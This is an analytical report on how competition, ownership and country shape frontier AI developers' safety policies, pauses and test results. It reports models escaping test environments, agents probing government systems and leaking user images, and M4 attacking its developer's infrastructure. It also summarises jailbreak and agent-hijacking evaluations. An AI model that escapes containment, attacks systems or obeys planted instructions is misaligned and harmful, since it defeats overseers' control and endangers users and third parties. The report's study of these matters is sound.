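Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover some models used only inside the company and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to think that an honest statement of limits is better than a promise nobody will keep. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Governments would have found a pause believable as a warning because it would have been expensive, whereas a critical Risk Report published alongside a new product would attract much less attention. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by then, and some of them may copy the weaker promise without the additional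 disclosure.

OpenAI's change is less clear-cut. Its first Preparedness Framework allowed further development only of models whose risk, after safeguards, was "high" or below. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from systems with "Critical" capability, the most dangerous level. Both rules take safeguards into account, but the new one leaves more to judgement. A forum analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical level. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) reach the title's conclusion by examining which actions the framework requires, encourages or merely allows.

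The case against Google DeepMind and Meta rests on outside reviewers' judgement. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with catastrophic risk, asked seven experts to grade the main developers. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts". Several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, but their finding about Anthropic matches the company's own account.

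All four companies are based wholly or partly in the United States and compete for many of the same customers. Commercial pressure could explain why they all retreated, but the change in American politics could explain it nearly as well.

In May 2026, however, OpenAI published a second framework, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* rules out deploying a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless OpenAI reduces them first. The passage makes no exception for what rivals release, though OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

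### Competitor-contingent clauses

Under its own framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", the company wrote in April 2025. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would "still keep safeguards at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

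Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was among the parts of the framework that drew criticism. It ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful company with a dangerous model. The four conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response, and because OpenAI must announce any adjustment, the change is easier to check than a private decision would be. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

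Anthropic's older clause worked similarly and grew broader over time. Williams and Freund write that the first version applied only in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

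Under Version 3, Anthropic instead starts from a lower level of promised safeguards and raises it in certain situations. Two of its commitments concern "highly capable" models, roughly those able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their protection and to delay until it can.

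In terms of the inequality, both promises apply when a company loses little by waiting. A company with a clear lead loses few customers by delaying a release, and a company whose rivals are all being careful has less reason to fear that they will rush ahead. Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race against a careless rival, when it would lose the most by waiting. It does say it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it made its freedom to do so more explicit in version 3.1.

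The condition about careful rivals is also hard to satisfy. It covers every competitor that has a highly capable model or soon will, so a single secretive company could prevent it from applying. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether the condition is met. A developer's country could therefore affect safety at companies abroad if its weak disclosure rules keep them from finding out how careful the developer is.

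| Policy | What the company compares | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 | Whether another developer is passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Whether another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, under four conditions |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Whether it alone has a highly capable model | Anthropic delays until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead |
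| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Whether all rivals with such models are demonstrably careful | Anthropic matches them and delays if necessary |
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | How capable its model is beside the best open-weight and frontier models | DeepSeek adds analysis and approvals before publishing the weights |

These clauses show that competition affects how much safety a developer will promise. They do not prove that money is the motive, because a company could sincerely believe that the world is safer with a careful developer at the frontier. But any company can claim to be the careful one, and this argument always favours the decision that also earns revenue.

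### DeepSeek's tiers

DeepSeek published its AI risk management policy on December 3, 2026, more than three years after Anthropic published its first. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns by comparing its unreleased models with other companies' best. L1 models are less capable in the relevant area than the strongest open-weight models, and DeepSeek may publish their weights once they pass the applicable safety tests. L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight models but are less capable than the frontier models that companies offer only through their own services. They need further risk analysis, safeguards and the approval of a new ethics committee. L3 models have reached the frontier, and DeepSeek may publish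 their weights only if an assessment finds that the remaining risk is far enough below the company's red lines.

According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek sets a separate tier for each kind of risk, so a model could be in L1 for manipulation and L3 for cyberattacks. It also assesses downloadable weights separately from its website and API. It tests the weights without the filters it runs on its servers, which is the right test for an open-weight developer.

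The tiers create a different problem from the American clauses. OpenAI and Anthropic consider how careful their rivals are, while DeepSeek considers how capable its rivals' models are. Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is slightly better at cyberattacks than any open-weight model, which puts it in L2. If Alibaba then publishes a better one, DeepSeek's model falls to L1 and needs less scrutiny, although it can do as much damage as before. DeepSeek can reasonably argue that releasing its model adds little risk, since an attacker would download Alibaba's instead. But if several developers reason this way, each release makes the next one easier to approve, and the total danger rises without any company appearing to take a large step.

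The top tier is stricter in principle because it depends on red lines as well as rivals. It may seldom apply for now, since DeepSeek V4 was months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's committee consists mainly of its own managers and staff from its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the company invites outside experts when it sees a need. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), Liu Xiaojie doubts whether any AI company will strictly follow its own rules when they conflict with its commercial interests.

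Foreign law may have influenced DeepSeek's policy. Its title uses "systemic risk", a term from the EU's AI Act, and its four areas nearly match those in the framework that OpenAI wrote for California and the EU. Such influence would come from the jurisdictions where DeepSeek sells rather than the one where it is based, though DeepSeek could also have borrowed the list of areas from other developers.

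### Testing to a faster schedule

Unlike a policy change, a cut in testing time usually leaves no public record, so the best evidence that commercial schedules affect testing comes from what developers say about its pace. In 2025 OpenAI announced a growing set of automated tests that could "keep up with this faster cadence" of improvements to its models, while experts continued to do slower, deeper studies. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025), a copy of a TechCrunch report, describes the purpose as speeding up product development. Automated tests can catch problems that occasional human studies miss, but OpenAI was still fitting its tests to the pace of development.

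Anthropic had promised a comprehensive assessment of its models every three months. In 2024 it changed this to every six months, because the shorter interval forced its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

Another of Anthropic's changes is harder to defend on grounds of thoroughness. On May 14, 2025, shortly before putting its third level of safeguards (ASL-3) into effect for the first time, the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. According to the policy's changelog, few employees could manage such a theft, and the dangers in question came mainly from users who got around the model's safeguards. That may be correct, but Anthropic changed the standard in the same month that it had to start meeting it, and outsiders cannot know whether the launch schedule played a part.

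### The pauses and delays of 2026

Developers have sometimes resisted commercial pressure. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders of important software, giving up sales to everyone else. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed the training of new models.

OpenAI announced the first of these slowdowns on August 18. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In its statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also cited early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. The framework apparently helped to slow the company down, even though it is voluntary and has a competitor-contingent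 clause.

Liu Xiaojie explains that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. This pause was narrower than the headlines suggested. Some of the work had resumed by the time of the announcement, although the largest planned run remained on hold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI also introduced monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that the monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity monitored.

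OpenAI accepted these costs even though its operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, while its revenue had grown 18 percent. Some shareholders were disappointed that it was falling behind Anthropic, which took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter. A company that responded only to investors would have had a strong reason to keep going. But the break-in at Hugging Face had made the danger public and given OpenAI much more to lose from a second accident. In the inequality, both Δp and s had risen.

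OpenAI paused training again in September, for the second time in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The French site Le Recul reports in *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) that OpenAI suspended the training, testing and tool use of its most powerful models on September 25 without setting a date for resuming. Its models had gained access to four Australian government systems and published 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. Four days after the suspension, the site reports, OpenAI released a new model that it had classed as Critical for cybersecurity.

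If Le Recul is right about the sequence, OpenAI was willing to delay future products but not the one it was ready to sell. These decisions may be consistent, since a model can be ready for the public, behind filters and monitoring, while a stronger one is still unsafe to train. But pausing training costs little immediate revenue compared with cancelling a launch. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

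OpenAI's November 18 post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, is weak evidence that the company paused a third time, though reports in November and December can give that impression. Liu Xiaojie writes that OpenAI explained that day that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. The post is a general account of how OpenAI contains, tests and monitors its models, and the pauses the company had announced before then were those of August and September.

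On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes his reason, which was to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety projects. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve later ones.

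Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay, which makes it different from OpenAI's pauses. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January. The essay also called for an industry-wide slowdown, but Anthropic did not make its delay depend on anyone else's.

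The company could afford the delay better than most because it had raised $81 billion in its stock market listing on November 19 and was still selling its current products. Investors didn't appear to object. ABC News reports that the shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have caused the rise, but it suggests that shareholders don't always punish delay. They may have expected safer products, or admired the company for being confident enough to wait.

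Nobody outside either company can fully verify these accounts. The reports about Anthropic agree with Amodei's essay because they rely on it, and only insiders know whether the model would have been ready for training in November. However, a listed company takes a legal risk if its chief executive misleads investors about its schedule. Liu Xiaojie mentions sceptics who saw OpenAI's August pause as marketing and feared that other developers would use safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly.

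The slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence that companies under commercial pressure will sometimes give up time for safety. OpenAI paused for two weeks, and its largest run was still on hold afterward. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks, although no new accident had forced it to. The slowdowns are weaker evidence about release decisions, because neither company is known to have withdrawn a major product that was already earning money.

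### Price competition and investors in China

Chinese and American developers now put commercial pressure on each other. Liu Sha (2026) reports in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that Z.ai charged $4.40 for a million output tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces) from GLM-5.2, while Anthropic charged $10 for the same number from Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI decided to cut the price of one GPT-5.6 model by 80 percent and another by 20 percent, and Anthropic abandoned a planned price rise. A Chinese developer can thus make it more expensive for an American one to delay a release, even though they answer to different governments.

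Chinese developers have many users but have had less success getting them to pay. Liu Sha notes that on OpenRouter, Chinese models accounted for the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. Chinese developers also have to keep up with one another. On the day TechNode reported DeepSeek's risk policy, it also reported new models from the Chinese developers Alibaba and MiniMax.

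A small listed company can be under more pressure to release than its sales suggest. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, or about $2 million a week, so if it lost every sale during an eight-week delay, it would lose about $16 million. That is less than the $50 million that the company in the example would save by waiting, so on revenue alone Z.ai should finish its tests. But if the delay made investors doubt its growth and its $65 billion market value fell by 1 percent, shareholders would lose $650 million.

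Z.ai's stock market listing gives it the same kind of commercial motive as an American company, whether or not it has acted on that motive. Some of its Chinese rivals are listed too. A comparison that treats Chinese developers mainly as arms of the state would leave out this motive.

### Does ownership predict conduct better than country?

Some people think that who controls the company matters most for safety. Where one founder has the final say, no board or investor can easily overrule a dangerous decision, and founders who keep control of an AI company may be unusually willing to take risks. People with this view point out that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, each controlled by one person, have looked weaker on safety than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

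But a founder with that much power can also stop a project that shareholders want. Control by one person should produce more extreme decisions in both directions, much as concentrated power does in a state. Even if reckless and cautious decisions are equally common, the cautious ones may not offset the reckless ones, because one developer can push the whole field forward by releasing a model but cannot hold it back by pausing. If so, a group of companies run by strong-willed founders would be more dangerous than a group run by committees, even if the average founder were no more reckless than the average committee.

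There is little evidence that founder control predicts a company's safety grade. Reviewers convened by the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which are based in the United States, China and Europe respectively. Founder control could explain the first two grades but not Mistral's, since Mistral has several founders and outside investors. Axios also reports that Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous index, while xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Neither company changed its country or its controlling founder in that time, so something else must explain the changes in rank.

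Ownership doesn't explain the retreat from pause pledges any better. Very different owners control the four companies, from OpenAI's non-profit foundation to Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. Under Anthropic's rules, the board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to hold the company to its public mission. This arrangement was designed to resist commercial pressure, but the company still dropped its pledge, partly because of competition. Before its listing, Anthropic planned to give its founders extra voting power as protection against public shareholders, according to an August headline from Yicai, Liu Xiaojie's outlet. Anthropic's delay came soon after the listing, but a single decision can't show that the founders' votes made the delay possible.

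With so few developers, the effects of country, ownership and market position are difficult to separate. DeepSeek may offer a better comparison. It grew out of a hedge fund, so it probably had less need than most to please outside investors, yet it was among the last of the main developers to publish a risk policy. In November 2026, Yicai ran a headline about a DeepSeek funding round of about 100 billion yuan with 31 investors, but put a question mark after the claim that the deal was complete. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would keep control. If the deal goes ahead, the company will have new investors but the same founder and home country, so its decisions about which weights to publish will be easier to compare before and after.

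## How companies' safety practices compare across countries

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades, compares the safety practices of nine companies, of which five are American (counting Google DeepMind), three Chinese and one French. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, lets outsiders test its models before release and protects employees who report problems. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, and averaged them.

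| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States and United Kingdom | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ | Yes |
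| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | D | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D- | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | D- | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

### How much of the difference follows region

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74, a difference of about one letter grade. But the American scores range from 0.65 (xAI) to 2.66 (Anthropic), a gap nearly twice as large as the one between the national averages. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba both score higher than xAI.

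Region accounts for about 53 percent of the variance in the nine companies' scores. The squared differences between each company's score and the overall average of 1.27 add up to 5.72. Replacing each company's score with its region's average reduces that sum to 3.05. Nearly all the rest of the variance comes from differences among the American companies.

Mistral inflates this share. It is the only European company, so its region's average is its own score, and region appears to explain that score perfectly. Leaving Mistral out reduces the share to about 43 percent.

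Because the sample is so small, region would account for 25 percent of the variance on average even if someone shuffled the regions among the nine companies at random. Among the eight American and Chinese companies, the figure would be 14 percent. Of the 56 ways to pick three of those eight companies, three give an average as low as the real Chinese one, so chance alone would produce an average this low about 5 percent of the time.

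A bigger problem is that the scores also follow market position. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the highest scores and also build the strongest models. Dividing the nine companies into those three and the other six accounts for about 85 percent of the variance in scores. Comparing this split with a split by region is somewhat unfair, because the dividing line falls exactly where the scores drop most, but it does show how few companies produce the national gap. The other two American companies, Meta and xAI, average 0.99, only a quarter of a grade above the Chinese average.

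A company at the frontier meets new dangers earlier than its rivals, and it usually has more money for safety staff and more to lose from an accident. None of the three Chinese companies was at the frontier when the institute collected its evidence, so the scores can't show whether one of them would have behaved more like Anthropic or xAI if it had been. The scores show an association between country and safety practice that several causes could produce.

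The grades of companies from the same country have also diverged since the index's previous edition in December 2025, when Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all received a D. By July 2026, Meta had risen to a D+, Z.ai had fallen to a D-, and xAI and DeepSeek had received failing grades, although the institute had added two indicators and a reviewer between editions.

### What the reviewers could see

The reviewers relied mostly on what companies had made public, and the gap between American and Chinese companies is widest where the reviewers relied on it most. In risk assessment, which covers a company's own tests and the outside testing it arranges, all three Chinese companies got an F. The American average is 1.8 points higher when the letter grades are converted back into numbers. In current harms, which includes benchmarks that outside researchers run, the American lead is only 0.1 points.

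An F for risk assessment from the Future of Life Institute may reflect poor disclosure rather than poor practice, as may a blank in the AI Agent Index. The institute admits that it's difficult to tell the two apart, and it had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful.

The grades for current harms have the opposite bias. Reviewers marked xAI down over reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images of minors, and marked Meta down over children's safety, which had led to a $375 million jury finding. American courts and journalists helped expose such cases, so American companies probably lose marks here because of the same openness that helps them in risk assessment.

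Some indicators also suit Western companies better. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary commitments, including reports to a process run by the G7, a group of rich democracies that doesn't include China. Another of the five is whether the company answered the institute's 35-question survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer, so they lost credit and reviewers had less evidence about them. These four average 0.58, against 1.83 for the five that answered. But answering doesn't guarantee a good score, since Z.ai answered and scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba.

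To reduce bias, the institute gave reviewers a separate account of how laws, technical standards and official guidance in China affect what Chinese companies do and disclose. Without it, reviewers might have assumed that a company with no published policy had no obligations. The account makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes it harder to test whether country matters, because any credit reviewers gave a company for the rules it works under makes jurisdiction part of its score. In its recommendations to all three Chinese companies, the institute writes that the rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership".

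The reviewers' backgrounds may also have affected their assessments, because the institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain and each expert decided how much a missing document should count. Six of the seven work in North America or Britain, and one, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing.

xAI had published a safety framework, which none of the three Chinese companies had, but it still scored below two of them overall in the index. Its *Grok 4 model card* (2025) cites outside testers who found that the model could not carry out a complete cyberattack as well as a human professional. The company concluded that Grok 4 posed a low risk of malicious use and loss of control. Reviewers for the index found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on whether its models could automate AI research. They also found nothing in xAI's procedures that linked a dangerous test result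 to a decision about release.

Mistral finished last although the European Union has some of the world's most extensive AI rules. According to the institute, Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI. Being based in a heavily regulated democracy evidently doesn't guarantee that a developer's practices are careful, though one company's result isn't enough to show that European regulation fails.

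### How often developers publish their tests

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, used a simpler measure than the Future of Life Institute's experts. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, and found a published safety result for 31 of them. Only nine had a result at or before launch, when it could still have affected customers' decisions to use the model or led outsiders to object to its release. The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

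These numbers are strong evidence that the companies habitually release models without publishing safety results, but weaker evidence about how much they test. SemiAnalysis could not count tests that companies kept private, including any results they gave only to Chinese regulators. The 857 releases also average about 95 per company. A developer may publish one model in several sizes and then release specialised versions, and the total counts each minor variant the same as a flagship model. The period begins in 2021, before safety reports were common anywhere.

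It's unclear whether anyone has made an equivalent count for American companies. It would have to include their small models, minor updates and image generators as well as the flagships that come with long system cards. The American figure would probably be higher than 3.6 percent, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish much more about their main models, but how much higher is unknown. American companies can also publish late. xAI's card for Grok 4 is dated August 20, 2025, six weeks after the model's launch, so its results would not count as available at launch.

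*The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers agents rather than all models, and it includes companies from both countries. Ten of its 30 agents had no documented safety framework. Only five of the 30 came from Chinese companies, so at least half of those ten came from elsewhere.

Of the index's 240 entries about safety, 135 are blank. The five Chinese agents have eight entries each, so they could account for at most 40 of the blanks. Even if the Chinese developers published nothing about safety, the developers of the other 25 agents left out at least 95 of the 200 items the researchers looked for, or 48 percent.

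### Who checks the developers' work

A company's own test results are more believable if someone independent has checked them. Leading developers in the United States invite outside organisations to test their models, but choose the testers and control their access. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also offer to pay the testers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some external testing took place only after its staff had used the model widely inside the company. That is too late to guard against a model escaping or misbehaving before release.

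An audit goes further than a test, because the auditor examines whether the company's own evaluations were sound and whether it followed its rules. Anthropic's framework includes commitments to third-party audits, but one reviewer found that the company had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Another noted that Google DeepMind had no formal audit. The institute concludes that almost no company in any country obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. It also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. In such a trial, some people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others without it, to measure how much difference the model makes.

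China's best-established outside tester is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank that published its first AI safety evaluations in April 2024. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, describes plans to test coding models, AI smartphones and model development platforms. ChinAI had earlier judged CAICT's programme the clear leader in regular updates among three Chinese safety benchmarks. But CAICT doesn't publicly attach scores to companies, as ChinAI's *Abandoned?* explains. In one round, CAICT tested 15 Chinese models and left most of the results anonymous.

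Anonymous results can't help customers avoid an unsafe model or help journalists embarrass its developer. The results could still be useful if CAICT tells each company how it compares with the others, since Ding found that private comparisons work well among airlines and nuclear operators. A government-affiliated tester may also be able to press for changes that a paid contractor could not. But it may not be independent of the state, which matters particularly on questions where the state's interests differ from the public's.

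China also has outside testing that is less closely tied to the government. Concordia AI, Brian Tse's organisation, runs its own platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models. A May 2026 post in its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

Open weights make some of this checking easier, because any laboratory with enough computing power can test them without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Testing a closed American model usually requires the developer's cooperation, at least for a version without filters. So although Chinese developers have published less about their models, they have often given outsiders more to examine. However, outsiders get the weights only when everyone else does, so their tests come after release.

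### The change in late 2026

Both large comparisons ended before Chinese practice began to change. The index's evidence ends in June, and SemiAnalysis's count ends in mid-September. On November 4, Tencent (2026) announced its new model, Hy4, and promised to publish the weights and system cards within days. The system card is 81 pages long and includes evaluations by outside organisations. This was a marked departure from the usual practice of the nine companies in SemiAnalysis's count, which included Tencent.

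According to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026), Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make the model less useful for attacks. This suits an open-weight model, because teaching a model something it never learned takes more data and skill than removing a trained refusal. But it also makes the model less useful for defense, since defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

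Other Chinese companies have become more cautious about publishing weights. Z.ai adopted a staged release, which widens access to a model in steps. DeepSeek followed with its tiered risk policy in December. MiniMax kept some capabilities out of the public version of its new M4 model, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. MiniMax will offer those capabilities to a limited set of research institutions in China.

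Regulation is one possible cause. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had started building a benchmark to evaluate AI models. Developers might well improve their testing before the state begins to grade it. But the concerns Chen mentions include data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), while Tencent and MiniMax were mainly worried about more dangerous capabilities. China's older rule requiring companies to register public chatbots can't explain the timing, since it had applied for three years while most releases came without a published safety result. Officials may have given new instructions in private, but there is no public evidence that they did.

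The dates fit foreign criticism better as an explanation. The press reported SemiAnalysis's figures in early October, less than four weeks before Tencent's launch. In July the Future of Life Institute had urged Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to publish safety frameworks, and DeepSeek released its policy in December. But Tencent had to decide which data to leave out before it finished training Hy4, and it probably did so before SemiAnalysis's report appeared. Criticism may have persuaded Tencent to publish more about its precautions, but it is less likely to be why Tencent took them.

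Customers may also have had some influence. Chinese developers want foreign businesses to build on their models, and Tencent's English-language announcement presented Hy4 as responsible open-source AI, with a focus on cybersecurity and biological safety. A company choosing a supplier might find an 81-page system card reassuring. However, none of the reports about Hy4 or M4 mentions a customer demanding better safety tests.

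The best-supported explanation is that the models became more dangerous. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described the excitement over GLM-5.2, which could match models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. M4 had more dangerous abilities. Ma writes that in MiniMax's own tests, it broke modern cryptographic schemes that had no publicly known breaks, and combined software flaws to escape its test environment and attack the company's infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its internal defences as a result. A developer whose systems have been attacked has a reason for caution that doesn't depend on regulators or foreign critics. Anthropic, which operates under a different government, had restricted Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026 for a similar reason.

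Developers may hold back a model's weights to protect revenue as well as the public, since anyone who wants to use the model has to pay the developer for access until the weights are released. MiniMax's decision to reserve the restricted capabilities for Chinese institutions could also reflect national security concerns, since a model that finds unknown software flaws is valuable to any state.

The next round of Chinese releases should help show which explanation is right. If regulation is the main cause, developers with weaker models should also start publishing safety results, because the rules would apply to them. If stronger models are the cause, the change should be concentrated among the few companies near the frontier, and many of the smaller releases that made up most of SemiAnalysis's 857 will still come without safety results.

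## How models from different countries perform in safety tests

Testing models avoids some of the problems of comparing companies' documents. A tester can put the same dangerous questions to a Chinese and an American model and count how many each one answers, whatever their developers have published. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has done this since 2025, and American models have generally refused more of the questions. We need to know how CAISI ran the models to judge how much of that difference comes from the developers' countries.

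### DeepSeek in 2025

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, summarized the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Most of the 19 benchmarks measured performance, but two of the main findings concerned safety.

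The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on frontier US models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. DeepSeek's models also repeated more misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives than the US models did, though this finding concerns state influence rather than safeguards.

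These are very large differences, but they describe models that DeepSeek has since replaced.

### Mixed results for GLM-5.2

By July 2026, when CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the results depended much more on the type of danger.

To test for hijacking, CAISI ran each model as an agent in a simulated office with emails, a calendar and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model and used the most effective ones in the final test. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that keeps searching for new attacks suited to a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. The second test used only one malicious task and one type of material, so it is a weaker basis for ranking the models.

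CAISI also asked 30 questions about cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of 10 practical tasks that involved writing code to exploit software flaws. Those tasks were not framed as openly malicious, and defenders do similar work, so a model that always refused them would be less useful to defenders too.

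GLM-5.2 did worst against the American models in biology. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than they did, and in more detail, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct, so a confident but useless answer would count against a model.

GLM-5.2's answers often became less detailed when CAISI used a jailbreak, so an attacker who gets a model to respond may gain little from the answer. This is a reason for caution about the 94 percent figure from 2025, which counts responses but doesn't measure how helpful they were.

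### What the other 2026 evaluations add

CAISI's other evaluations of Chinese models in 2026 provide less information about safeguards. In May, CAISI (2026) published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro that covered only capability and cost. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

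One test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

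The institutes tested the closed American models with their filters switched off, because they wanted to measure the most the models could do. The results therefore can't show whether K3 refuses less than American models do. The American models were more dangerous than K3 in these tests, but the public can use them only with the filters on, whereas anyone who downloads K3 can run it without filters.

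### Country and form of release

In its safety tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used the American models through online services with the developers' filters on, as ordinary customers would. It ran the Chinese models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 from downloaded weights, without adding filters. CAISI warns that tests of the Chinese companies' own services might produce different results, especially for security and safeguards.

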